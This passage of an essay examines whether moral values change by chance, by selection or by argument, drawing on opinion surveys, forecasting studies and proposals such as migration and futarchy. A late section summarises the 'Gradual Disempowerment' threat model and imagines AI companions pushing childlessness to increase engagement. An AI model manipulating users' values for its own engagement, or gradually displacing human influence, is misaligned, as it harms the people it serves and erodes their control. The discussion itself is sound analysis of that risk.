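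On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For an average issue, the chance that the parties had switched sides between any two of the eight worlds was 49 percent, about the same as a coin toss. The party split among everyone who came after the first ten people had a correlation of 0.67 with those ten people's answers, but only 0.18 with the split among people who had answered alone.

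This is strong evidence that luck can affect who holds an opinion, but weaker evidence that it can affect how many people do. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favor robot lawyers in one world, and the figures are reversed in another, total support is the same in both, assuming the parties are equal in size.

Macy and colleagues also ran the experiment as a game with 2,310 new participants. Before giving an opinion, each person chose the most plausible explanation for their party's position and predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. These tasks weakened social influence, which the researchers had expected them to strengthen. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, while the correlation with the answers of people who chose alone was 0.69. Briefly thinking about what a statement meant apparently made luck less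 important. This is mildly encouraging for a long reflection, although participants only picked one of three ready-made explanations.

Nobody in these experiments had anything at stake, and most participants spent a few minutes on questions they had never considered. Parents know much more about family life than a teenager does about an unfamiliar band, so we can't infer from these results whether people might just as easily have come to approve of slavery. But social influence is stronger outside the laboratory, because friends argue, parties campaign and newspapers repeat the same message for years.

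The experiments are a better guide to questions that are new to everyone, such as how many people should live in another galaxy. Early speakers could have lasting influence on such questions. Macy and colleagues saw no sign that their worlds were becoming more alike over time. Their participants knew only which party was ahead, so one dissenter usually didn't change what the next person saw. In van de Rijt's examples, each dissenter slightly reduced the visible majority. Real political opinion is often closer to Macy's experiments, since most people know which side favors a policy but not by how much.

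### Does security push values in one direction?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people care most about whatever was scarce while they were growing up. People who grew up hungry or in wartime tend to value order and material safety, while those who grew up secure are more likely to value freedom and self-expression. Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, added that wealth and education give people the means to run their own lives, and that they then want the freedom to do so and grant it to others. He calls the resulting values "emancipative". They include tolerance of divorce and homosexuality and less emphasis on obedience in children.

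If Inglehart and Welzel are right, the values of secure societies do not change at random. Arguments might not be what changes them either, since a person can become relaxed about divorce just by growing up in comfort. But comfort may also be a reason to change some values. Obedience can keep a child alive in a dangerous place and is less useful in a safe one, so parents who stop insisting on it may be adjusting sensibly.

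Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has used representative samples from many countries since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions about values, all of which were asked in every wave up to 2022. Most countries became richer in this period. If wealth had the same effect on values everywhere, poorer countries should have followed richer ones, perhaps after a delay.

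National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 percent for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. On the issues that diverged most, average attitudes became more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa.

Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between their first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.

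Wealth alone cannot explain this. Hong Kong and Canada both had an income of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about twice that by 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Several rich countries in the Middle East have also remained very religious. These cases are a problem for Hanson and for Inglehart and Welzel, who all explain liberal values by national wealth.

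Inglehart's theory may be compatible with less liberal attitudes in some rich places, because it concerns the conditions in which people grew up. Someone who was sixty in Hong Kong in 2020 grew up when the city was much poorer than Canada. Saudi Arabia and Qatar may also not have been rich for long enough. It would be stronger evidence against the theory if people who grew up rich in those places were no more liberal than their grandparents.

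Countries can also grow apart temporarily while all moving toward the same view. Suppose support for a view follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but the second starts twenty years later. Support might be 12 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second, then 73 and 27 percent, and later 95 and 72 percent. The gap would widen from 10 points to 46, then narrow to 23. Jackson and Medvedev found that divergence slowed in the later waves, which is consistent with either a gap that will eventually close or a lasting split.

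*Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, an earlier comparison of 18 countries between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, found more agreement. The countries generally shifted toward the traits of rich, individualist Western countries, though at uneven speeds, and there was some convergence in the qualities that parents want in their children. The two findings are partly compatible. For example, Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half.

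In *World Value Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls Jackson and Medvedev's results "mildly good news". Rich Western countries changed a lot, but the rest of the world did not follow, so there may be more variety for selection to act on than he had feared. He adds that the new differences have little to do with fertility, that the world's elites are probably much closer to the Western trend, and that ordinary people tend to follow elites eventually. He still thinks diversity is far too low.

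He may be right about elites, but Jackson and Medvedev compared national averages, which cannot settle that question. Their results do count against the strong version of the monoculture claim, that people everywhere already share one set of moral attitudes. Wealth and global media have been spreading for forty years without producing such agreement.

The pattern also counts against pure chance, since random changes in national values should have made about as many regions less emancipative as more emancipative. But the countries that moved together are mostly neighbors with similar religions and close ties, so they are not independent cases. Over the period, geographic closeness became a better predictor of similar values between countries, with its standardized effect rising from 0.16 to 0.35.

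### How stable are the values of safe countries?

If the struggle to survive keeps values stable, they should be less stable in safer countries. *Cultural Churn*, a 2025 preprint, measures how much a country's whole set of values shifts, in any direction, from one survey to the next. Its index adapts a measure that geneticists use to compare populations, and a score of zero means the answers did not change. The study covers 71 countries between 1989 and 2022.

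Canada scored 0.004, New Zealand 0.007, the United States 0.014 and Sweden 0.022. Egypt, which had a revolution in 2011, scored 0.075, and Rwanda scored 0.084. Latvia scored 0.081 in the years around the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the least stable countries, values shifted within several years by as much as they differ between nations.

Safety does not seem to make values unstable. The supplement to *Cultural Churn* compares thousands of statistical models with different combinations of controls. Freer countries had more stable values in every model. Richer countries also had more stable values in a simple comparison, but this result often disappeared when the models controlled for other differences. Neither the threat of disease nor the death rate from external dangers was clearly related to stability.

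Rapid change in how people live did go with instability. Countries whose economies grew faster had less stable values, whichever other factors the models included. Countries with strict norms and little tolerance for deviance also had less stable values, so strictness evidently does not keep values stable. Hanson blames both a fast-changing environment and peace and plenty for cultural drift, and these findings support the first explanation more than the second.

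Attitudes that change little from one survey to the next can still change greatly over centuries, though. A country that shifts slightly in the same direction every decade can end up further from its starting point than one that swings back and forth. Sweden has a low score, yet Hanson lists it among the leaders of the Western trend. Some scores also depend on very little data. Canada's, for example, comes from a single pair of surveys.

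### Do better arguments win?

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and their colleagues in Sweden have tested directly whether views with better arguments gain support. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* sets out their theory. Liberals and conservatives both accept moral arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Conservatives also accept arguments about authority, loyalty and purity, but most liberals find these irrelevant, so they persuade fewer people. As people hear arguments in daily life, opinion should move toward the position with more arguments that both groups accept.

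To measure this, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Participants tick the ones that support their own view on an issue, and then the ones they think their opponents would use. A position's argument advantage is

average of (share who tick an argument for the position − share who tick it for the opposite position)

taken over the widely accepted arguments only. It can range from −1 to 1. These are some of the group's scores for the United States.

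| Position | Argument advantage |
|---|---|
| Same-sex couples should have the right to marry | 0.47 |
| Adultery is wrong | 0.13 |
| Pornography should be illegal | 0.00 |
| Murderers should face the death penalty | −0.04 |
| Children sometimes need a good hard spanking | −0.36 |
| White people may keep Black people out of their neighborhoods | −0.51 |

The scores depend little on who ticks the arguments, because people who disagree about an issue still mostly agree on which arguments support which side. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) extended this result across populations in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, and the group has now tested the measure in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel.

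The group's main study, from 2019, compared such scores with American opinion on 74 issues between 1972 and 2016. Positions with stronger links to harm and fairness gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and the stronger the link, the faster they gained. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* says opinion on same-sex marriage changed rapidly because supporters appealed to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion on banning pornography changed more slowly because both sides have strong arguments. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (2023) analysed 35 policies and found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support.

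If moral attitudes follow reasons, disapproval of adultery should grow despite the general trend toward sexual freedom, because adultery harms the betrayed spouse and is unfair to them. Americans became more tolerant of premarital sex after the early 1970s, but the share who called adultery always wrong rose from about 70 percent in 1973 to about 80 percent in the 2000s. A theory that secure people simply become more permissive would not predict this rise.

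In all these comparisons, the researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. Once a view is widely accepted, people may find it easier to think of fair-sounding arguments for it, so some of the correlation could come from popularity's effect on the arguments.

A forecast avoids this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions for 102 issues before the next round of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, came out. If y is the share of people who hold a view, their model assumes that log(y/(1 − y)) changes by a fixed amount c each year, where

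c = α + β × argument advantage

They estimated α and β from past trends. If c is 0.05, for example, a view with 30 percent support would reach 54 percent in twenty years.

The new survey included 60 of the issues. The forecast got the direction of change right for 68 percent of them, where guessing would get about half, and was significantly more accurate than a prediction of no change. But it performed only about as well as extending past trends, and it explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much opinion changed.

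Conditions were bad for forecasting. The pandemic forced the survey to move from home interviews to online questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol suddenly shifted opinion about the police, racism and free speech for people who favor military rule. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 issues connected with these events, the forecast got the direction of change right for 76 percent of the rest and explained 39 percent of the variation. They decided to leave those issues out only after seeing the results, so the earlier figures, which cover all the issues, are the fairer test.

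Even in that set, moral change is not wholly random, and arguments help to predict it. But the theory does not cover sudden events, and it depends on free discussion. Strimling told Nautilus that people need to make effective arguments and make sure that others are discussing the question. A government or social movement that suppresses discussion could therefore stop the process.

### Are harm and fairness a local taste?

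*Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which an argument succeeds when it fits what the listener already values, whether or not it is sound. In the model, the population moves toward the views of whichever group has the narrower set of values.

For example, suppose half the population accepts only arguments about harm, while the other half accepts arguments about harm and purity equally. One position has harm arguments behind it, and its rival has just as many purity arguments. In the long run, everyone in the narrow half adopts the first position and the broad half splits evenly, so the first position has 75 percent support. If the narrow half accepted only purity arguments instead, the rival would have 75 percent. A group therefore gains influence by refusing to count some kinds of argument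 as reasons, whichever kinds it rejects.

Experiments suggest this asymmetry is real. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

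So the trend shows that people respond to arguments that start from premises they already accept. It does not show, as Huemer thinks it does, that liberal views are correct. Conservatives share the concern about harm and fairness, so that concern is not a local taste, but the liberal refusal to give any weight to authority, loyalty or purity may be. Someone who thinks purity is a real moral consideration will see the trend as a steady loss of moral knowledge, and the opinion data cannot prove that person wrong.

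This could also explain why attitudes in Asia and Africa barely changed. If few people there reject arguments from authority and purity, arguments from harm and fairness have no special advantage, and the theory predicts little movement. Nobody seems to have tested this. In Brazil and Israel, the researchers studied which arguments support which views, and they have predicted trends only in the United States and Britain.

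Arguments do pull moral opinion toward a target, as in the earlier model, but the target depends on what people already count as a reason.

### Changing minds or changing generations

A society's values can change because adults change their minds or because young people with different values replace the old. Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) attribute cultural change around the world to economic development and generational replacement. They also find that about half of the variation between countries is specific to each country, so old national differences can persist even as one generation replaces another.

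Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined 183 questions that the same Americans answered several times over four years. When answers changed, most soon changed back, which suggests passing moods or careless answers more than persuasion. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. For most questions, the results fit the idea that people settle their attitudes early and keep them.

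Same-sex marriage was an exception. Dawn Baunach (2011) found that the share of Americans who opposed it fell from 71 percent in 1988 to 52 percent in 2006. About two thirds of the decline came from people changing their minds, and the other third, about 6 of the 19 percentage points, came from younger generations replacing older ones.

An optimist about moral reasoning would hope to see adults change their minds, but such changes don't prove that reasoning caused them. Many Americans learned in those years that a friend or relative was gay, which gave them relevant new information. Others may have noticed that opposition was becoming embarrassing. Generational replacement is just as ambiguous, because young people can adopt a view after hearing the arguments on both sides or because their friends hold it. Where adults rarely change their minds, a society's values change mostly through replacement,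 so even an excellent argument may need several decades to alter them. That delay matters if a period of reflection lasts one century, but hardly if it lasts ten thousand years.

### Different causes for different values

The case that arguments shape moral views is strongest for views about how to treat people, where harm and fairness clearly favor one side. In Western countries these views have moved in the same direction for decades, without the reversals that fashion would produce, and the strength of the arguments helps predict how fast the views move. Self-interest, which Cofnas stresses, is harder to rule out than fashion. But children cannot vote or campaign, and the share of Americans who thought that a child sometimes needs a good hard spanking still fell from more than 80 percent in 1986 to about 70 percent in 2012. The change was slow, but it suggests that arguments about harm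 can change views without a powerful group behind them.

Attitudes to religion, obedience and authority depend much more on a country's history and neighbors. Wealth and contact with the West have each affected these attitudes differently in different countries. Anyone who expects all secure societies to reach the same values in these areas must assume that the slower countries will eventually follow.

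Where the arguments are evenly balanced, opinion can reverse. According to Gallup, support for the death penalty in the United States rose from 42 percent in 1966 to 80 percent in 1994, then fell to about 53 percent by 2024. Violent crime also rose and fell during those decades, so many people may have been responding to danger, even though the reversal looks like fashion. As with the tests on baby names and grammar, the record of an opinion over time is not enough to show what caused it. Opinion on how many children people ought to have may be similar, since it is easy to make arguments about harm and fairness on both sides.

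Chance probably matters most for questions that nobody can yet judge from experience. Many of the questions a long reflection would be meant to settle are of this kind, such as whether to fill other galaxies with people and what those people should be like. A group that spoke early and happened to favor large populations could shape opinion for a long time. Later generations might correct the accident if they knew the alternatives and could disagree without penalty, but they would have no experience of other galaxies to help them notice it.

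## What could tie changes in values to reasons

A civilization that expected its values to drift could set up correction mechanisms in advance instead of relying on debate alone. Supporters and critics of the long reflection have proposed several such mechanisms, but most would push values toward something other than correctness, such as survival or popularity.

### Letting people move

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests keeping many different societies and letting people move fairly freely between them. He writes that if people leave one society for another, that gives "at least some evidence" that the second is better for those who moved. He doesn't treat faster growth or higher fertility as signs that a society is morally better.

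Moving is expensive and often painful, so a decision to move is better evidence of what someone wants than a survey answer. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A society that loses people at this rate has to reform or shrink, and this correction doesn't require anyone to die.

Migration favors whatever attracts people who are able to leave, including low taxes and mild winters as well as honest courts. Animals and future people can't choose where to live, and enslaved people who fled risked capture and severe punishment.

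Larks objects that a pleasant society may depend on others to sustain it. Suppose a million adults live in Upland, where couples raise four children each, and half of the children move to Lowland when they grow up. Couples in Lowland raise one child each. Lowland's population will settle at two million adults. People keep arriving and nobody leaves, so Lowland looks like the better society. But if Upland closed its border, Lowland would shrink by half in every generation.

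Larks also sees a conflict with another part of MacAskill's plan. MacAskill wants to keep any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps by capping countries' populations, which he compares to antitrust law. The society that most people wanted to join would reach its cap first, and arrivals would then stop, however attractive it was. People might also rush to get in before it filled up. Larks adds that antitrust law doesn't prohibit a company from becoming a monopoly by making better products.

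Governments could avoid part of this problem by counting applications instead of arrivals. They could also let a full society found another with the same laws, as medieval towns copied Magdeburg's laws. But applying is much easier than moving, so applications are weaker evidence, and a league of daughter societies could be as dangerous as one large country.

### Bringing selection back

Hanson wants a corrective force that doesn't depend on what people currently find attractive. The most direct way to get one would be to restore the conditions of 1700. In *Our Big Oops*, he considers breaking the world into small, insular groups, but thinks this would be hard to enforce and bad for innovation. He also considers a return of poverty, war and disease, which might help but would do terrible harm. Even these measures might not restore enough selection. Later, in *The end of culture*, he sets both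 options aside as terrible or infeasible.

The world has enough people for selection to work. Ten billion people could form a thousand cultures of ten million each. By the earlier formula for the spread of norms, a new norm with a 1 percent disadvantage would then have about a 1 in 24 billion chance of taking over. But selection would work only if the cultures stayed separate and some of them failed.

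Separation is hard to maintain. Geneticists' rule of thumb is that about one migrant per generation is enough to keep two populations from drifting far apart, and a broadcast can reach far more people than a migrant can. Large societies also suppress differences that offend them. In the nineteenth century, the Mormons built a separate society in Utah, where some men had several wives. In 1887 the US Congress dissolved the church's legal corporation and authorized the seizure of much of its property. Three years later, the church's president announced an end to new plural marriages.

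In *Pay Pariah Cults?*, Hanson considers doing the opposite and paying people to create and join cultures that differ from the dominant one. The cultures would have to be viable and able to stay different, for instance through suspicion of outsiders. The scheme would pay little for unusual food or music and more for contrary views on war, slavery, democracy or the equality of the sexes. Hanson recognizes that most people would refuse because they regard the wrongness of slavery as an established moral truth, while his scheme treats it as a guess about what helps a culture last. He accepts that even a ruler who broke the norm against military aggression would count as a hero under the scheme if he were starting a new culture of aggression.

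A subsidized slave society would have victims from its first day, while a norm that gave its holders only a small advantage might take longer to spread than the reflection lasts. Migration is also a less reliable test when societies are insular, because children who never learn about other ways of life are not really free to choose them.

Hanson now prefers to replace accidental selection with deliberate steering. He says this requires people to learn how to manage culture, to build governments that achieve the goals they set, and to care more about adaptation. He considers all three difficult and the last one hardest.

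### Trying out ways of life

People could learn more about managing culture by running trials, as the title of Hanson's post "Directed Culture Trials" suggests. In a simple trial, some communities would adopt an unfamiliar norm, researchers would compare them with other communities, and people elsewhere could copy whatever worked. Whole communities would have to take part, because a couple acting alone can't find out what life is like where everyone has four children.

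Evans (2024) recommends testing new forms of democracy in this way, so that people discover a design's flaws before they build a new state on it. Evans prefers to test them in small grassroots communities that create their own rules, and finds American states unwieldy, though they are supposed to serve this purpose.

*Scaling up* (2021) points out, however, that laboratory studies usually involve a few people interacting in simple ways for minutes, so applying the results to the real world is speculative. A trial of family norms would also take decades. Researchers would have to wait about 25 years to see how the children of a village with a four-child norm turned out, and 50 to see how those children raised their own.

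Researchers would also need many villages. If average life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, typically varies by half a point between villages with the same norm, they would need about a hundred villages with each norm to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points. Few governments today would wait 50 years for an answer, but a reflection lasting ten thousand years could fit two hundred such trials, one after another.

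Good results may still fail to spread. According to *Managing multilevel cultural evolution in theory and practice* (2022), people have repeatedly found methods that improve a group's culture, but the methods usually remain unknown outside the place or field where they began. For example, a method that works in business doesn't easily reach government. Hanson (2019), in *Best cause*, blames academic incentives for a similar problem. Academics are rewarded for studying existing institutions and testing new ones in simplified experiments, but not for adapting a promising idea to messy social life.

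A trial can also shift values only toward the outcomes researchers choose to measure. It might show that parents of four are more tired at forty and less lonely at eighty, but not how to weigh one against the other, or whether a child who would not otherwise have existed has gained anything.

### Betting on policies

To steer culture, a government has to choose policies that will achieve its goals. Hanson proposes futarchy, in which citizens vote on values and bet on beliefs. In his manifesto *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators judge which policies would raise it.

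1. Representatives define the measure, and officials commit to calculating it at a later date.
2. Someone proposes a policy, such as paying parents for each child.
3. Traders bet on how high the measure will be if the government adopts the policy, and separately on how high it will be otherwise.
4. The government adopts the policy if traders expect a higher value with it than without it.
5. The market cancels all bets on the option not chosen and refunds the traders. The other bets pay out once officials have calculated the measure.

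Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100, and each ticket pays the measure's value in dollars after twenty years. If tickets conditional on the payment trade at $62 and tickets conditional on no payment trade at $58, the government adopts the payment. Someone who thinks $62 is too high can sell. If the measure turns out to be 55, the seller gains $7 per ticket, ignoring interest, and the buyer loses $7.

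Traders in betting markets have a financial reason to be right, regardless of which views are fashionable. *Futarchy* reports that betting markets at Hewlett-Packard consistently predicted printer sales better than the official forecasts did. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports that several cryptocurrency organizations and an Indian health agency were testing futarchy.

Prices can still be misleading. If officials could block the payment at the last minute, and would do so in a recession, tickets conditional on the payment would be worth more simply because it would go ahead only in good times.

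Even perfect prices would correct only beliefs about how to reach a goal. Voters would still choose the goal, based on values that drift. Hanson describes the resulting dilemma in *Culture As A Cruel Master*. A world government tied permanently to a simple measure, such as population or total output, would probably prevent cultural drift but get many trade-offs wrong, because people care about many other things. For example, it might make large families compulsory if traders expected this to raise the population. If the government instead updated a more complex measure every few years to match current values, the measure would drift with the culture.

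A safe measure would have to stay fixed and still be acceptable to people whose culture had changed. Hanson finds it very hard to see what such a measure could be. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he proposes a compromise that gives perhaps 30 percent of the weight to how soon a sacred long-term goal is reached, such as a million people living in space. A collapse of civilization would delay that goal. The remaining weight would go to ordinary goals such as peace, income and leisure. He thinks people might suffer proudly for a sacred goal but might abandon an ordinary one that demanded large sacrifices.

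The goal of having a million people in space is a proxy for survival, so Tan's warning about proxies applies. A government could reach the goal by neglecting other things that a civilization needs to last. Once the government succeeded, the goal would no longer protect anything, and people whose values had drifted in the meantime would choose the next goal. A sacred goal of living in space would also be awkward for a civilization that had paused to decide whether to settle space.

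*Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?* reports 25 polls Hanson ran on X about what people would want the measure to include. The median respondent discounted future benefits by 2.1 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit a century away counts for an eighth as much as the same benefit today, and one a thousand years away counts for about a billionth. The date when a million people live in space ranked 18th out of 32 possible outcomes, just ahead of population and fertility.

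Few people answered the polls, and users of X are not a representative sample. But Hanson concludes that values would have to change greatly before futarchy had a chance of fixing drift. If he is right, futarchy would work as an anchor only for people who already cared a great deal about the distant future.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily, and the polls give this doubt some support. Seven of the 32 outcomes looked to Hanson like ways to achieve others on the list, though he allows that people might value them for their own sake.

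### Betting on survival

A government could also make survival itself the measure. In *Toward adaption futures*, Hanson proposes surveying a large sample of people about hundreds or thousands of cultural traits, then repeating the survey in a century or two. If n(x) is the share of people who have culture x today, and f(x) is the share who have it later, the success of that culture is

a(x) = f(x) / n(x)

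A group's score is the average of a(x) across its members. Traders would bet on these scores, and groups could reward leaders who raised them.

Suppose 20 percent of people hold a four-child norm today and 40 percent hold it a century from now. The norm scores 2, while the two-child norm, which falls from 80 to 60 percent, scores 0.75. But perhaps a quarter of those who favored two children changed their minds because housing became cheap. The people who already favored four would then get credit for a change they didn't influence. Hanson would estimate such general trends and adjust for them. He wants to keep the adjustments simple so that nobody suspects the statisticians of favoring particular groups, and he doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

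A norm also gets the same score whether it spread through argument, large families or force, so the bets would reward adaptive values, not necessarily correct ones.

Hanson himself raises a strong objection. A company's share price is already a market estimate of its long-term success, and its chief executive has the power and the incentive to raise that price. Even so, he says, company cultures keep decaying, and two thirds of corporate programs to change them fail. Hanson thinks the average quality of company cultures stays high because of new companies with good cultures, not because old ones reform. A worldwide monoculture would have no new cultures entering from outside.

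Hanson therefore suggests practicing on companies first. Traders would bet on how particular policies affect a company's culture and how its culture affects its share price, so each could focus on the links they understood best. He notes that companies stay in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, for less than 20 years, and blames this mostly on their cultures going bad. A reader suggested that companies on the list have usually been lucky, and that their luck runs out. If so, the turnover is weaker evidence of cultural decay than Hanson thinks.

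### Making values harder to change

Constitutions, sacred texts and rules that require large majorities keep values close to where they already are, rather than moving them toward a new target. This is useful if people start with good values or can't tell which of their customs matter. The manioc recipe was a custom whose importance was hard to see. *Tradition is smarter than you are* retells another of Henrich's examples, in which European explorers died in deserts, jungles and the Arctic where hunter-gatherers had thrived for generations.

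In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson observes that old people find new houses and gadgets reasonable, but also see that their society's deepest values have apparently changed. A civilization could respond by requiring larger majorities to change more basic norms.

Such rules also protect mistakes. The United States Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred amendments to that clause until then. Fixed wording also doesn't guarantee a fixed meaning. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that the Fourteenth Amendment permitted racial segregation, and in 1954 that the same text forbade it in public schools.

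In the earlier model of values as a point on a line, if there is no corrective force, slowing all change tenfold lowers the expected squared error after a hundred centuries from 109 to 19. But if there is a weak pull toward correct values and the civilization starts with a squared error of 100, the same slowdown raises the final error from about 10 to 43. Slowing change is therefore most useful to people who already have good values or have little hope of correcting bad ones.

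A better rule would hold back changes driven by fashion more than changes driven by sound argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a majority that depends on fashion has a 30 percent chance of surviving each generation, while one that depends on a sound argument has an 80 percent chance. If three successive generations had to confirm every change, about 3 percent of the fashionable changes would pass, compared with 51 percent of the reasoned ones. The rule would also delay changes by about ninety years and block nearly half of the good ones. It would work only where sound arguments outlast fashions and people stay free to repeat them.

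### Separate groups that compare conclusions

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose five groups spend a thousand years working separately on a question with ten possible answers. If each group chose at random, all five would agree with probability 10 × (1/10)⁵, or one in 10,000, so luck would be a poor explanation for their agreement.

Five groups could inherit the same bias, and that bias could be a good one. If it gave each group a 70 percent chance of choosing a particular answer, all five would choose it about 17 percent of the time. If good arguments instead gave each group a 70 percent chance of finding the correct answer, all five would find it equally often. Their agreement alone can't show whether the bias or the arguments produced it.

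History offers examples of both kinds of agreement. Confucius and the Jewish teacher Hillel lived at opposite ends of Asia, about five centuries apart, and both taught people not to do to others what they would hate themselves. But people on both sides of the Atlantic kept slaves long before 1492. Neither side had copied the other, but both were tempted by forced labor because it benefits whoever controls it.

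Agreement would be more informative if the groups started from very different positions. If one group grew up with a two-child norm, another with a four-child norm and a third with no norm, a shared starting bias would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. The groups should also record their conclusions and reasons before comparing them, or the less admired groups might defer to the most admired one.

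Groups that can't talk to each other learn little from each other, as Christiano notes, and someone has to keep them apart for centuries. The groups may also reason well and still disagree, if reflection can lead to more than one conclusion. The civilization would then know how much its values depend on its starting point, but it would still have to decide what to do.

### Reflecting while expanding

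Larks would prefer people to reflect while the economy grows and settlers spread to other galaxies. Settlers who deceived themselves about their air supply would die, so daily life would still reward accurate thinking. Distance would also keep cultures apart without any government enforcing it. A message to a star 50 light-years away would get no reply for at least 100 years.

This selection favors survival and, above all, speed. If some settlers stop to study each new star and others move on at once, those who move on will reach most of the stars first. Distance may not restore selection between settled worlds. If defending a world is much easier than attacking it, its people could ignore their neighbors and let their values drift.

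Mistakes would also be hard to reverse. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could spread 100 light-years from Earth in a thousand years, across a region with roughly ten thousand stars. If people on Earth then realized that the settlers' way of life was deeply cruel, a radio message could reach all the settlers within a century, but they could ignore it. Ships traveling at the same speed as the settlers' would take a thousand years to reach the farthest settlements.

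A compromise would be to expand only where people could still correct their mistakes. Radio signals reach Mars in minutes, and settlers there would probably depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. Larks's argument requires people to do difficult practical work, and they could do plenty of it without leaving the solar system.

### Culture that no longer needs people

Christiano hopes that trustworthy AI systems could compete on people's behalf and so protect their deliberation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe an opposite risk in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Until now, culture has needed people to create it, pass it on and live by it. A culture that badly harmed its members risked losing the people who carried it, so even unplanned cultural change stayed roughly compatible with human life. If AI systems come to produce and spread most culture, this constraint could weaken.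 People might lose their influence gradually, without any single event that prompts them to resist.

Suppose AI companions came to recommend childlessness because users without children spent more time talking to them. In the past, a community that adopted such a norm shrank unless it attracted converts, and the norm eventually declined with it. AI companions could keep promoting the norm no matter how few people were left.

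Hanson sees a possible benefit in AIs having cultures of their own, because these could add to cultural selection. In *The end of culture*, he suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replaced humans throughout the economy, because capitalism already runs most of the AI world. Culture could then become adaptive again, but a culture that flourishes without people would not necessarily be good for them.

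### Survival, popularity and argument

The anchors can be sorted by what a norm needs in order to spread or last under each of them.

| What the norm needs | Anchors that favor it |
|---|---|
| Survival: its holders last and multiply | Insular cultures, bets on cultural survival, expansion |
| Popularity: people choose it | Migration, futarchy with a measure that voters keep updating |
| Good argument: its reasons persuade people who started elsewhere | Separate groups that compare reasons, AI advisers that shield deliberation, delays that outlast fashions |

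Culture trials, and futarchy with a fixed measure, could go in any row, depending on what people decide to measure.

Anchors that favor survival are the strongest, because a culture without children disappears whatever its members believe. Anchors that favor argument select for something better, but they are weaker, because a group can ignore a sound argument for centuries without being harmed. Organizers could strengthen them by rewarding groups that reason well, but might reward the wrong thing. In *Survival of the sloppiest*, Cutts (2026) interviews Paul Smaldino about how this happens in science. Researchers pass their methods on to their students, who use them to compete for academic jobs. If the incentives are wrong, bad methods can spread even when nobody is trying to cheat.
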